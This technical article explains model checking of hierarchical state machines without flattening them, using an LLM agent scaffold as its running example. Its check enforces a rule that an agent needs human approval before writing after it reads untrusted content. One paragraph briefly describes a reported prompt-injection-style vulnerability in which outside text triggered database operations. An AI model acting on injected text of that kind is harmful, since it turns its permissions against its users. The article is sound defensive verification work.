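# Model checking hierarchical agent control flows without flattening them

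## State machines, temporal properties and agent scaffolds

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system with finitely many states obeys a given rule in every possible run. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field in the early 1980s. Engineers have since applied it to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, as the three founders recount in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award.

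The software around a language model is a more recent candidate for such checks. A language model maps text to text, so developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called an agent scaffold, to let it search the web, edit files or send messages. The scaffold controls when the model is called, which tools it may use and what happens next. Scaffolds can have nested control flow, for example when a workflow calls a sub-workflow that calls tools. The usual way to check a nested system is to flatten it first by replacing every call with a copy of the part it calls, which can make the number of states grow exponentially. Algorithms that work directly on the nested description can avoid much of that growth.

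### Flat machines and runs

A flat machine is a finite state machine whose states contain no other machines. In *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, Alur and Yannakakis represent flat machines as Kripke structures. Each has a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of transitions (ordered pairs of states), and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state.

As an example, the machine TOOL STEP models one step in which an agent may use a tool. It starts in *choose*, where the language model picks an action. In *read*, the agent takes in untrusted content, such as a web page. In *approve*, a human approves, and in *write*, the agent changes something outside itself. The states *ok* and *fail* end the step. Transitions lead from *choose* to *read*, *approve*, *write* and *fail*, from *read* to *ok*, from *approve* to *write*, and from *write* to *ok*. The states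 *read*, *approve* and *write* each carry a label of the same name, and the other three carry none. The transitions have no probabilities, and the language model is represented as a black box that might take any of the four transitions out of *choose*.

A run is a sequence of states that begins at the initial state and follows transitions, for example *choose, approve, write, ok*. A state is reachable if some run visits it. To find all reachable states, a program starts at the initial state and keeps following transitions to states it has not yet seen. This takes time proportional to the total number of states and transitions.

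The theory mostly deals with infinite runs because it was first applied to operating systems and protocols that are not supposed to stop, but agents do stop. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make a finished run infinite by repeating its last state forever. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, instead interpret rules directly over finite sequences.

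### Two rules in temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about programs in a logic of time. His version had the operators F and G; with the later additions X and U it became linear temporal logic, or LTL. Each operator says something about a position in a run:

- X p: p holds at the next position.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that.
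- F p: p holds now or at some later position. This is the same as "true U p".
- G p: p holds now and at every later position. This is the same as ¬F¬p.

A machine satisfies an LTL formula if the formula holds at the first position of every run. LTL cannot express some properties a developer might want to check, such as "from every state, a restart remains possible". This property depends on how runs branch, so it needs a different logic, CTL.

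Suppose the developer of an agent wants this rule: once the agent has read untrusted content, it must not write until a human approves. A first attempt is

G(read → (¬write U approve)).

This demands too much. The operator U requires that the approval eventually comes, so an agent that reads a page and then finishes without writing anything would break the formula. The version that matches the intention allows for that case:

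G(read → ((¬write U approve) ∨ G¬write)).

We call this the approval rule. It is fairly lenient, since a single approval covers any number of writes until the agent next reads something untrusted.

A second rule requires that whenever a human approves, the write eventually happens. In LTL this is G(approve → F write). Replacing F with X gives a stricter rule, which requires the write to be the next step.

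The approval rule is a safety property. It requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows in a finite run. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, formalize this with a bad prefix, a finite sequence that cannot be extended to satisfy the property. Here a bad prefix is any sequence with a *read* and a later *write* and no *approve* between them. The follow-through rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. It meets Alpern and Schneider's definition because any finite sequence can be extended to satisfy it by adding a later write. Replacing F with X makes the rule a safety property, because any violation then shows one step after the approval. The first attempt at the approval rule combined safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example of a property that is neither a safety nor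 a liveness property, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), a checker for agent workflows, uses "a -> F b" to mean that b must follow a before a occurs again. Although the same formula expresses a liveness property in standard LTL, here it expresses a safety property, because a finite run can violate it.

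### Monitors and model checkers

A monitor is a small finite automaton that reads the events of a run one at a time. Once the run breaks a safety property, the monitor enters a bad state and stays there. The monitor for the approval rule needs three states. It starts in *clean*, and each event moves it as follows.

| Monitor state | on read | on approve | on write | on anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
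| clean | tainted | clean | clean | clean |
| tainted | tainted | clean | bad | tainted |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

Turning an arbitrary formula into a monitor can produce a very large automaton. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton for all the bad prefixes of an LTL safety formula may have to be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They instead build an automaton that detects at least one bad prefix of each violating run. For the formulas people naturally write, using it takes no more computation than ordinary LTL checking. Rules for agents have been short so far. The basic patterns that Xavier and colleagues compile need two or three states each, and a rule with a deadline of k steps needs k + 2.

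To check a safety property, a model checker searches the product of machine and monitor, whose elements are pairs of a machine state and a monitor state. Each transition moves the machine and passes the label of its new state to the monitor. If the search reaches a pair whose monitor state is *bad*, the path to that pair breaks the rule, and the checker returns it as a counterexample. If the search runs out of new pairs first, no run of the machine breaks the rule. TOOL STEP and this monitor have 6 × 3 = 18 pairs in total, and a search from *choose* and *clean* reaches seven of them, none with the monitor in *bad*. Liveness properties take more work to check because a violating run is infinite, so the checker has to look for a bad cycle.

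Clarke remarks in the Turing lecture that some people use model checkers for the counterexamples alone.

The search takes time linear in the size of the product, so the main difficulty is the size of the machine. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system's description, a problem called state explosion. Emerson and colleagues give two standard causes, concurrency and data. A system of n concurrent processes with m states each can have m^n states, so ten processes with ten states each can produce ten billion. Similarly, an n-bit counter has 2^n states. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this problem in the worst case, and much of the field's research has focused on special kinds of systems where the worst case does not arise. Nesting, which entered system design mainly through statecharts, is another source of growth.

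### Statecharts

*Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) adds several features to ordinary state diagrams so that they stay readable for large systems such as avionics. It develops the notation using a digital wristwatch as an example.

States can contain other states. A system in an outer state is in exactly one of the states directly inside it. A transition drawn from the border of the outer state applies to every state inside it, so a single arrow can express that pulling the yellow handle ejects the seat in every airborne state.

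A state can also split into parallel regions, which are active at the same time, so that the system is in one state of each region. Harel points out that two regions of a thousand states each give a million combinations. The diagram contains only two thousand states, but a checker that enumerates combinations must still handle a million. Regions can also interact, since an event in one can trigger a transition in another, and a transition can require another region to be in a particular state.

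Transitions may begin and end at any depth. A cross-level transition enters or leaves a nested machine without using its declared entry or exits, for instance by jumping to a state two levels down. A history entrance returns the system to the inner state it most recently occupied. For example, after an alarm beep, Harel's watch goes back to the display it was showing before.

These features were hard to define precisely. *Model Checking of Statechart Models Survey and Research Directions* (Bhaduri and Ramesh, 2008) describes several competing semantics. For example, when an outer and an inner transition conflict, the commercial tool STATEMATE gives priority to the outer one, while the Unified Modeling Language (UML) gives priority to the inner one. Most of the verification methods in the survey translate the hierarchy into the flat input language of an existing model checker, which makes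 the model grow exponentially. The survey also notes that the algorithms that worked directly on the hierarchy covered a simpler model than Harel's, without cross-level transitions, parallel states or variables.

### Agent scaffolds

Terms for the program around a language model are not yet settled. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, report that some authors use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before a run, such as prompts and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that executes it. They call the whole layer the harness because, they argue, the two phases do not stay separate in practice. The distinction matters little for control flow.

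That control flow varies a good deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One runs a fixed pipeline with no feedback, and another searches a tree of candidate solutions. Seven rely mainly on a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, and 11 of the 13 combine several such patterns. Rombaut also finds scaffolds that offer delegation to a sub-agent as an ordinary tool, which amounts to nesting. It is unclear how common nesting is. The sample leaves out platforms for coordinating many agents, where one would expect more of it, but Rombaut cites a separate study of 2,926 code repositories in which developers rarely configured sub-agents.

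Some scaffolds make the hierarchy explicit. *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model inside a hierarchical state machine. At each state, the machine lists the available transitions, and either a fixed rule or the model picks one. It keeps Harel's nested states but leaves out parallel regions and history. Google's Agent Development Kit builds agents by nesting sequential, parallel and looping agents. Xavier and colleagues write that the hierarchy "must be flattened into a single graph" to check such an agent.

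The scaffold is also where many safety rules apply. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent may search and read on its own but needs the user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form. This rule addresses the kind of danger shown by another case they describe, a reported vulnerability in which the scaffold of a coding tool connected to a database handled text from outside users like trusted commands, so that the text could trigger database operations the agent was allowed to perform.

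### The running example

Alur and Yannakakis define a hierarchical machine as a list of machines whose vertices are either nodes, which are ordinary states, or boxes, which are calls to other machines on the list. Each machine has one entry node and may have several exit nodes, through which control returns to the caller. An edge into a box leads to the entry of the called machine, and an edge out of a box starts from a specified exit of that machine. A machine may call only machines further down the list, which rules out recursion, and execution is sequential.

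The example has three machines. Some node names recur, but the nodes are distinct.

| Machine | Nodes | Boxes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCHESTRATOR | start (entry), done, stop | task 1 to task 4, each calling TASK | start → task 1; ok exit of each task → the next task; ok exit of task 4 → done; fail exit of any task → stop |
| TASK | plan (entry), ok (exit), fail (exit) | step 1 to step 3, each calling TOOL STEP | plan → step 1; ok exit of each step → the next step; ok exit of step 3 → ok; fail exit of any step → fail |
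| TOOL STEP | choose (entry), read, approve, write, ok (exit), fail (exit) | none | choose → read, approve, write, fail; read → ok; approve → write; write → ok |

An agent of this shape works through four tasks of up to three tool steps each and stops at the first failure. A state of the run is identified by both the node and the boxes that contain it, so *choose* in step 2 of task 1 is a different state from *choose* in step 3 of task 4. The labels depend only on the node, so *write* counts as a write wherever it occurs.

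Four boxes share one definition of TASK, and three share one definition of TOOL STEP. The description therefore needs only 12 nodes and 7 boxes, while the flattened machine has 87 states. A computer can easily handle 87 states, but each further level of shared calls multiplies the count again. Three questions remain: whether a checker can decide the approval rule with work that grows with the size of the description instead of the flattened machine, which features of real scaffolds bring back the larger amount of work, and how far the verdict can be relied on when a language model makes the choice at *choose*.

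## What flattening multiplies and what it leaves alone

The running example's growth from 19 vertices to 87 states comes entirely from boxes sharing machines. If every box had called its own machine, flattening would have added no states. Many authors also use "flattening" for translations of statecharts with parallel regions, which multiply states for a different reason. Published statements about how much flattening enlarges a model seem to conflict largely because they concern different inputs and outputs.

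### Copies from sharing

Alur and Yannakakis define the flat version of a hierarchical machine by induction, starting from the machines that contain no boxes. The states of the flat version of a machine M are:

- every node of M, and
- every pair (b, v), where b is a box of M and v is a state of the flat version of the machine that b calls.

Writing out nested pairs gives a list of boxes followed by one node, such as (task 1, step 2, *choose*). Each edge of M becomes one transition, and an edge into box b leads to the entry node in b's copy of the machine that b calls. Each transition from u to v in that machine's flat version becomes a transition from (b, u) to (b, v).

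This construction also defines what a hierarchical machine means. In *Hierarchical State Machines*, Yannakakis says that a hierarchical machine satisfies a property if its flat version does. Flattening before checking therefore gives the right answer by definition, and the only objection is the size of the flat machine.

Two boxes that call the same machine produce separate copies, since their pairs begin with different boxes. The number of flat states therefore follows a recursion:

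flat states of M = nodes of M + the sum, over all boxes of M, of the flat states of the machine each box calls.

| Machine | Nodes | Boxes | Flat states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOOL STEP | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| TASK | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 × 6 = 21 |
| ORCHESTRATOR | 3 | 4 | 3 + 4 × 21 = 87 |

All 87 states are reachable, so a search cannot skip any of them. The same recursion, applied to edges instead of nodes, turns the example's 23 edges into 121 transitions.

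Suppose the developer adds a top-level machine to work through five customer accounts, with three nodes and five boxes that each call ORCHESTRATOR. The description grows from 19 to 27 vertices, while the flat machine grows from 87 to 3 + 5 × 87 = 438 states. Another level of the same shape gives 35 vertices and 2,193 states. Each level adds eight vertices to the description and multiplies the number of states in the flat machine by about five.

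Flattening makes one copy of a machine for each chain of boxes that leads to it from the top. In the original example, 4 × 3 = 12 chains lead to TOOL STEP, so its six nodes become 72 of the flat machine's 87 states. A checker that searches the flat machine explores the same six nodes 12 times.

Alur and Yannakakis illustrate the effect with a digital clock. The top machine is a cycle of 24 boxes, one for each hour, which all call the same second machine. That machine is a cycle of 60 boxes, one for each minute, which all call a third machine, a cycle of 60 nodes, one for each second. This hierarchical description has 24 + 60 + 60 = 144 vertices. The flat clock has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 states, one for every second of the day.

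In general, the flat machine has O(|K|^depth) states, where |K| is the size of the description (nodes, boxes and edges together) and depth is the number of machines in the longest chain of calls. This is because a flat state is a list with at most depth entries, and each entry has at most |K| choices. The bound overestimates the running example, which has depth 3, because it includes lists that make no sense, such as a step that contains a task. Even counting only the example's 19 vertices gives 19³ = 6,859.

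The growth is exponential only if the depth increases. At a fixed depth of three, the flat machine grows at most with the cube of the description, which may well be manageable. Yannakakis gives a much worse example of deep nesting with reuse at every level, a chain of n machines in which each machine above the lowest consists of two calls to the next one down. Its description has size O(n), but its flat version is a path of length 2^n − 1.

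### Whether a smaller flat machine would do

For some hierarchical machines, no flat machine with the same behaviour is smaller than the expansion, though for others one might exist. In *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines*, Alur treats hierarchical and flat machines as automata with a symbol on each transition, and compares how large each kind must be to accept a given set of strings.

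One such set contains the strings w#wᴿ, where w is any string of n zeros and ones and wᴿ is the same string backwards. A hierarchical automaton can accept exactly these strings. Its lowest machine reads only the symbol #. Each higher machine has two boxes that both call the machine below it. A run reads a 0 before entering and after leaving one box, and a 1 before entering and after leaving the other. The box it enters determines which symbol it must read on the way out, so the chain of open boxes records w. Each level adds a constant number of vertices, so the automaton has size O(n).

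A flat automaton has no chain of boxes, so its current state has to record all of w. If it could reach the same state after reading two different strings w and u, and accept #wᴿ from there, it would also accept u#wᴿ, which is not in the set. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^n possible strings. This holds even for nondeterministic automata, which may have several transitions for the same symbol.

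However, hierarchy compresses only some kinds of behaviour. Control leaves boxes in the reverse of the order it entered them, which helps an automaton match a reversed copy of w. Alur states that every hierarchical automaton for the strings w#w, where the copy is in the original order, needs exponential size. Hierarchy also doesn't replace nondeterminism. Consider the strings in which some symbol equals the one n places later. A flat nondeterministic automaton can accept them with only O(n) states by guessing the position, but a deterministic hierarchical automaton needs at least 2^n.

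### Nesting without sharing

If only one box calls each machine, only one chain of boxes leads to each node, so each node appears once in the flat machine and the boxes disappear. Without sharing, the running example would need four separate definitions of TASK and twelve of TOOL STEP. Those definitions already contain the copies that flattening would make from the shared version. The unshared description has 87 nodes and 16 boxes, 103 vertices in all, and flattening reduces it to 87 states.

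Likewise, if a scaffold has fifty sub-workflows, each used in one place, and runs them one at a time, its flat version has as many states as the definitions have nodes. The flat version's size depends on how often the developer reuses sub-workflows and how many levels deep that reuse is nested.

Statecharts normally use this unshared form of nesting. In the definition used in *Flattening Statecharts without Explosions* (Wąsowski, 2004), every state except the outermost has exactly one parent, so the hierarchy is a tree. Wąsowski remarks that mainstream modelling languages had not adopted shared sub-hierarchies, but UML does have a notation that could express them. A UML "submachine state" refers to an entire state machine defined elsewhere (André, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification*). If several submachine states refer to one definition, the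 model has the same kind of growth as the clock.

Flattening an unshared hierarchy can still add transitions, because one arrow from the border of a composite (outer) state stands for many. Harel calls this the main way statecharts save arrows. In the wristwatch example, a single arrow for one button replaces the nine that a flat machine needs, one for each state in an update mode.

The running example would show the same effect if a user could cancel a task at any moment. A statechart would need only four arrows, one from the border of each task to *stop*. The flat machine would need one from each of the 21 states in each task, 84 in total. In the worst case, flattening copies every original arrow once for each innermost state, so the number of arrows grows quadratically. This makes the diagram harder to read but is rarely a problem for a model checker.

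History entrances are an exception to the rule that unshared nesting adds no states. A history entrance returns the machine to the inner state it last occupied, so the machine must store that state while control is elsewhere. Bhaduri and Ramesh note that for history at all levels, a translation has to store the whole inner configuration in a variable that keeps its value between transitions. This multiplies the number of states outside the composite state by the number of values the variable can hold.

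### Flattening with parallel regions

Parallel regions and variables multiply states even in a system with no nesting. Alur and Yannakakis point out that one could also model the clock as three flat machines running in parallel, for hours, minutes and seconds. These machines have 144 states in total, but combining them again gives 86,400 states.

This distinction helps in interpreting Bhaduri and Ramesh's survey. They claim in the abstract that flattening makes the state space grow exponentially, but later say only that it can, especially where a model shares many states and transitions. An ordinary statechart is a tree, so it shares none. If flattening it causes exponential growth, the cause must be something other than the nesting, usually its parallel regions.

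Wąsowski proves that any UML statechart, in the subset the paper defines, has a flat equivalent of at most polynomial size. This appears to contradict the abstract directly, but the proof depends on what counts as flat. Wąsowski removes the hierarchy but keeps the parallelism, so the output is a set of flat machines that run side by side and exchange signals through a queue. Wąsowski describes the expansion into a single machine, with one state for every combination of states, as "trivially exponential".

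The translation turns each group of alternative inner states into a small machine. These machines always exist, even when their surrounding state is inactive. To keep inactive machines from interfering, the translation replaces each test of whether the system is in state s with a test of whether s and all the states surrounding it are current.

Transitions are harder, because leaving one composite state and entering another can trigger many actions in a fixed order. The exit actions run first, from the innermost state outward, then the transition's own action, and then the entry actions, from the outermost state inward. In the flat version, the transition places one signal in the queue for each of these steps, and the small machines process the signals in order. A transition never needs more than a few signals per state, so the size of the flat description is at most about the square of the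 original's.

The result fails without the queue. A companion report, *Succinctness of Hierarchical State Diagrams in Absence of Message Passing* (Wąsowski, 2004), constructs statecharts of size s whose flat versions must be at least on the order of 2^√s in size. The flat versions may still consist of parallel machines, which can test one another's current states but cannot send signals.

The proof uses very regular statecharts. In one of them, the outermost state has two parallel regions with three alternatives each, and each of those alternatives has two regions of the same kind. This makes 57 states, counting regions as states. The system is always in one of three alternatives in each of six active regions, so it has 3⁶ = 729 configurations. Another level of nesting gives 345 states and about 4.8 million configurations.

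Every alternative emits its own output when the system leaves it. A single transition that leaves everything at once must emit the outputs of whichever alternatives were active, in the right order. With a queue, the flat machines can emit these outputs one after another. Without a queue, the only way to guarantee the order is to put the whole sequence on one transition, and each configuration has a different sequence. The flat version of the 57-state chart therefore needs at least 729 transitions to replace the original transition.

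The two results are compatible because one allows a queue in the output and the other forbids it. Wąsowski suspects that the polynomial method would not work for Harel's original statecharts either, because they keep pending signals in an unordered set, whereas UML keeps them in a queue.

Neither result covers sharing, which would make the growth steeper. In Wąsowski's charts, the number of configurations is doubly exponential in the depth, but the description also grows exponentially with depth because every part is written out in full. With sharing, the description can stay small. Yannakakis gives a bound of O(n^(w^m)) flat states for machines with n states each, at most w parallel parts and m levels, and shows that doubly exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

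### Small descriptions with large state spaces

A polynomial flat description does not make model checking polynomial, because a checker still has to search the combinations of the parallel machines' states. The polynomial translation of the 57-state chart produces 14 machines with three states each, apart from some trivial ones. These have up to 3¹⁴ combinations, about 4.8 million, not counting the contents of the queue, while the original chart had 729 configurations. The extra combinations arise because a machine in an inactive part of the chart still has a current state, whereas the original chart has none there. They may not all be reachable, but the translation gives a checker no advantage. Wąsowski writes in the companion report that heavy use of signals makes model checking harder, so model-checking tools cannot use this kind of flattening efficiently.

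The translation was meant for generating code. A running program holds only one configuration at a time, so it is unaffected by how many others are possible. Wąsowski built an optimized version into SCOPE, a code generator for small embedded devices, and compared it with an older version that kept the hierarchy. For the controller of an advanced coffee machine, with 275 states, the flattened program was 12% smaller and took 42% less time to process the same events. For an artificial chart with 1,121 states and heavy parallelism, the flattened program was also smaller, but 31% slower.

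Reports about flattening are therefore hard to compare unless they specify the output. *State Machine Flattening* (Devroey, Perrouin and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 30 publications that describe a flattening technique. The most common purpose was generating code (27%), followed by generating test cases (23%). Others flattened models for a model checker or to give a notation a precise meaning. All but one took flattening to mean removing hierarchy, and 70% also accepted parallel regions in the input.

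Few of these publications tested their methods thoroughly. Devroey and colleagues classed 93% as solution proposals, and only 27% included a substantial case study. Only 60% fully explained which input features they supported, and only Wąsowski's work handled history. Half of the publications came with a tool, but Devroey and colleagues found only five of these 15 online. André and colleagues, who surveyed the wider field of UML state machine verification from 1997 to 2021, also found that most of the prototype tools were no longer available.

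Devroey and colleagues also ran three flattening tools on a series of artificial models. Starting from a machine with one ordinary state, they repeatedly replaced each ordinary state with a composite state containing two parallel regions. None of the tools got past three levels. SCOPE and Umple stopped with errors at the third. SM2LIME took 0.05 seconds for two levels and 2.7 seconds for three, and by extrapolation would have needed more than 24 hours for four.

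These failures are weak evidence about nesting. SCOPE stopped because of a memory corruption error, which points to a bug, and it had processed much larger charts in Wąsowski's own tests. The slowdown in SM2LIME looks like a real explosion, but the number of innermost parallel regions in the models doubles at every level, from eight at the third to sixteen at the fourth. Devroey and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this growth and to the many orders in which the regions' transitions can occur. They did not test models with nesting alone, and none of their models reused a shared definition.

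## Checking a safety property without flattening

A search of the flat machine explores TOOL STEP's six nodes 12 times and finds the same paths through them each time. Alur and Yannakakis's algorithm, presented in 1998 and published in full in 2001, avoids this repetition. It searches each machine once, stores which exits it reached, and reuses that result at every other box that calls the same machine.

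### Searching each machine once

The simplest version of the algorithm checks reachability, that is, whether any run can reach one of a given set of target nodes, inside any combination of boxes. The algorithm is a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another. Its set *visited* contains nodes and boxes of the hierarchical description, not states of the flat machine.

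```
visited = empty set

search(u):
    if u is a target node:
        report "reachable" and stop the whole program
    add u to visited
    if u is a node:
        for each edge from u to w:
            if w is not in visited: search(w)
    if u is a box that calls machine M:
        if the entry of M is not in visited: search(entry of M)
        for each edge from exit x of box u to w:
            if x is in visited and w is not: search(w)

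search(entry of the top machine)
report "not reachable"
```

The program performs an ordinary depth-first search except at boxes. At a box, it searches the called machine if it has not already done so. It then continues along the box's outgoing edges, but only from exits it has found to be reachable.

Suppose there are no targets, so the search of the running example runs to the end. It goes from *start* to task 1, from there into TASK, and through *plan* and step 1 to *choose*. It visits all six nodes of TOOL STEP and returns to step 1. Both exits of TOOL STEP are now in *visited*, so the search follows the edges out of step 1, one of which leads to step 2. Since *choose* is already in *visited*, the search skips TOOL STEP this time and follows the edges out of step 2. It reuses the result for TASK in the same way at tasks 2 to 4. The search visits 19 vertices and follows 23 edges, whereas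 a search of the flat machine visits 87 states and follows 121 transitions.

The search stops as soon as it finds a target and never explores a machine that no reachable box calls. Alur contrasts this with working upward from the lowest machine, an approach that can waste time on machines that no run enters.

### Why one search is enough

The stored result is valid for every box that calls the machine, because flattening copies the machine's transitions unchanged into each box and the labels depend only on the node. Each of these boxes can therefore reach the same exits.

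In the calling machine, each box then reduces to its entry, its exits, and a direct edge from the entry to each exit that a run can reach. Alur and Yannakakis use this replacement to prove the algorithm correct by induction, starting from the lowest machine, which has no boxes and needs only an ordinary depth-first search.

The stored result must also be complete when a box uses it. The program searches all of a machine M before it follows any edge out of the first box that calls M. The search could reach another box that calls M while M is half-searched only if that box were inside M or inside a machine that M calls, directly or indirectly. That would be recursion, which the definition of a hierarchical machine forbids.

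The program calls *search* at most once for each vertex, and the work at a vertex is proportional to the number of edges that leave it. The total time is therefore O(|K|), whatever the depth of the hierarchy. For the digital clock, the search visits 144 vertices instead of 86,400 states. For Yannakakis's chain of n machines, whose flat version is a path of length 2^n − 1, the number of steps is proportional to n.

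However, the result covers nodes rather than flat states, so it can establish that some run reaches *write*, but not that a run reaches *write* in step 2 of task 3. Checking rules that depend on the caller in this way takes more computation.

Alur, Benedikt and colleagues, in *Analysis of Recursive State Machines*, express the same computation as three rules for deriving facts. For a machine with entry x, they amount to the following:

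- x can reach x.
- If x can reach u, and an edge leads from u to w, then x can reach w.
- If x can reach the entry of a box, and the called machine's entry can reach its exit e, then x can reach exit e of that box.

A program applies these rules until they produce nothing new. Only the last rule combines two derived facts, one about the caller and one about the called machine. Reusing a stored result means using the fact about the called machine again without rederiving it.

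### Adding the monitor

A write breaks the approval rule only if the agent has read untrusted content since the last approval, so the checker has to track the monitor's state as well as whether *write* is reachable. The monitor's behaviour inside a called machine depends on its state at the time of the call, so the checker cannot always reuse one result for every call to that machine. It needs a separate result for each monitor state in which a run may enter the machine.

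Alur and Yannakakis obtain these results by building a product that is itself a hierarchical machine. For each machine M and each monitor state q, the product has a copy M_q, which describes what M can do if the monitor is in state q at M's entry. In M_q:

- A node is a pair (u, r), where u is a node of M and r is the monitor's state after it has read u's label.
- A box is a pair (b, r), where b is a box of M. It calls copy r of the machine that b calls.
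- An exit is a pair (x, r), where x is an exit of M.
- Each edge of M appears once for every monitor transition that fits the label at the end of the edge.

Flattening this product gives the same machine, apart from state names, as flattening first and then pairing each flat state with a monitor state. The search from the previous subsections therefore works on the product unchanged, with the nodes whose monitor state is *bad* as its targets. The exits that the search reaches in M_q form the summary of M from q, a list of exits paired with monitor states.

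The size of the product gives the running time. Let a be the number of states of the automaton and |A| its size, counting both states and transitions. Each machine has up to a copies. Within one copy, consider an edge that leaves a box. The automaton may have been in any of a states when the run entered the box, and it may take any of its transitions as the run follows the edge. The edge can therefore appear up to a·|A| times in each copy, or a²·|A| times in all. Summing over all edges gives a time of

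O(a² · |A| · |K|).

Checking a flat machine of size |F| takes O(|A|·|F|) time. Checking the hierarchy directly replaces |F| with |K| in this bound and adds a factor of a².

The program can create a copy of a machine when the search first enters it with a new monitor state, so it need not build the whole product in advance. *On-the-fly Reachability and Cycle Detection for Recursive State Machines* (Alur, Chaudhuri and colleagues) gives a search of this kind for a more general model with variables and recursion. For each state it visits, the search records the entry state from which it got there. For each entry state, it keeps a list of the exits found so far and a list of the calls that led to it. When it finds a new exit, it goes back to those calls and continues from the point where each one returns.

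### The approval rule in the running example

The monitor for the approval rule has the states *clean*, *tainted* and *bad*. Below, ok/tainted means the run is at *ok* and the monitor is in *tainted*. None of the three entry nodes has a label, so the monitor does not change state when a run enters a box.

The search starts at start/clean and first enters TOOL STEP with the monitor in *clean*. From there the agent has four options:

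- It reads, which leads to read/tainted and then ok/tainted.
- It gets an approval and writes, which ends in ok/clean.
- It writes directly, which also ends in ok/clean because it has read nothing.
- It fails, which leads to fail/clean.

The summary of TOOL STEP from *clean* is therefore ok/clean, ok/tainted and fail/clean. The monitor never enters *bad*, so a developer who tested TOOL STEP alone, starting from *clean*, would find no problem.

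Back in TASK, a run can leave step 1 through *ok* with the monitor in either *clean* or *tainted*, so it can enter step 2 in either state. The checker already has a summary for *clean*, but it has to search TOOL STEP again for *tainted*. This time the edge from *choose* to *write* takes the monitor to *bad*, and the checker reports a violation.

The shortest violation spans two tool steps, because *read* leads only to *ok* and a single step therefore cannot contain both a read and a later write. The checker finds the violation because the summary from *clean* includes ok/tainted.

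### Rebuilding the violating run

A checker should also return the run that breaks the rule. When the search reaches *bad*, the calls of *search* that have not yet finished already give an outline of the run:

start/clean, task 1/clean, plan/clean, step 1/clean, step 2/tainted, choose/tainted, write/bad.

The run is still inside two of these boxes, task 1 and step 2. It has passed through step 1, and the outline skips what happened there. To fill the gap, the checker must have stored, for each pair it visited, the pair it came from. In the copy of TOOL STEP for *clean*, the exit ok/tainted came from read/tainted, which came from choose/clean. Replacing step 1 with these three pairs gives the full run.

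| State of the flat machine | Monitor |
|---|---|
| *start* | clean |
| (task 1, *plan*) | clean |
| (task 1, step 1, *choose*) | clean |
| (task 1, step 1, *read*) | tainted |
| (task 1, step 1, *ok*) | tainted |
| (task 1, step 2, *choose*) | tainted |
| (task 1, step 2, *write*) | bad |

If a depth-first search tried ok/clean before ok/tainted after each step, it would report a longer run than this one, with the read in step 2 and the write in step 3.

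Ball and Rajamani's *Bebop*, a model checker for programs whose variables are all true or false, finds short runs to a target state. It uses hierarchical trajectories, which are runs that may jump over a procedure call by using its summary. Bebop records the length of the shortest hierarchical trajectory to each state and, once it reaches the target, works backward one step at a time. It then expands the jumps on demand. A jump counts as one step however long the called procedure takes, so the expanded run may not be the shortest possible.

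Expanding on demand matters more for deep hierarchies. In Yannakakis's chain, a run that passes through the top machine visits 2^n − 1 states. If a violation came just after the top machine, the checker could find it in time proportional to n but would need exponential time to print every state of the run. The outline stays short even with a few jumps expanded at the developer's request.

### Repairing the tool step

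Suppose the developer removes the edge from *choose* to *write*, so that the agent can write only after an approval. The checker then recomputes both summaries of TOOL STEP.

| Monitor state at entry | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| clean | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean |
| tainted | the search reaches write/bad | ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/tainted |

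The summary from *clean* does not change, because the agent can still reach ok/clean through an approval. From *tainted*, the agent can now reach *write* only through *approve*, which first returns the monitor to *clean*.

The results for the remaining machines follow from these two summaries. A run that enters TASK with the monitor in either *clean* or *tainted* can leave it at ok/clean, ok/tainted, fail/clean or fail/tainted. In ORCHESTRATOR, a run can therefore enter tasks 2 to 4, and reach *done* and *stop*, with the monitor in either state. The search continues until there are no new pairs and never reaches *bad*, so every run of the repaired example obeys the approval rule.

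The repair is stricter than the rule requires, because the agent now needs approval even when it has read nothing untrusted. To keep the direct write in those cases, the scaffold would have to track whether the agent had read anything since the last approval. For instance, TOOL STEP could have separate exits depending on whether the agent has read anything, and after a read the scaffold could use a second version of TOOL STEP that lacks the direct write.

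### How much work this saves

The checker can stop at *bad*, so only the monitor states *clean* and *tainted* affect the size of a complete search. For each vertex of the description, the checker stores up to four entries, one for each combination of the monitor's state at the machine's entry and its current state. A search of the flat machine stores at most two pairs per state. The table also includes the two further levels from the previous section.

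| Model | Most entries with the hierarchy | Most pairs after flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4 × 19 = 76 | 2 × 87 = 174 |
| With one more level | 4 × 27 = 108 | 2 × 438 = 876 |
| With two more levels | 4 × 35 = 140 | 2 × 2,193 = 4,386 |

On the repaired example, the hierarchical search stores 46 entries (14 for TOOL STEP, 20 for TASK and 12 for ORCHESTRATOR), and the flat search visits 134 pairs. Both figures are well below the worst case because many combinations cannot occur. For example, the monitor is always in *tainted* at *read*.

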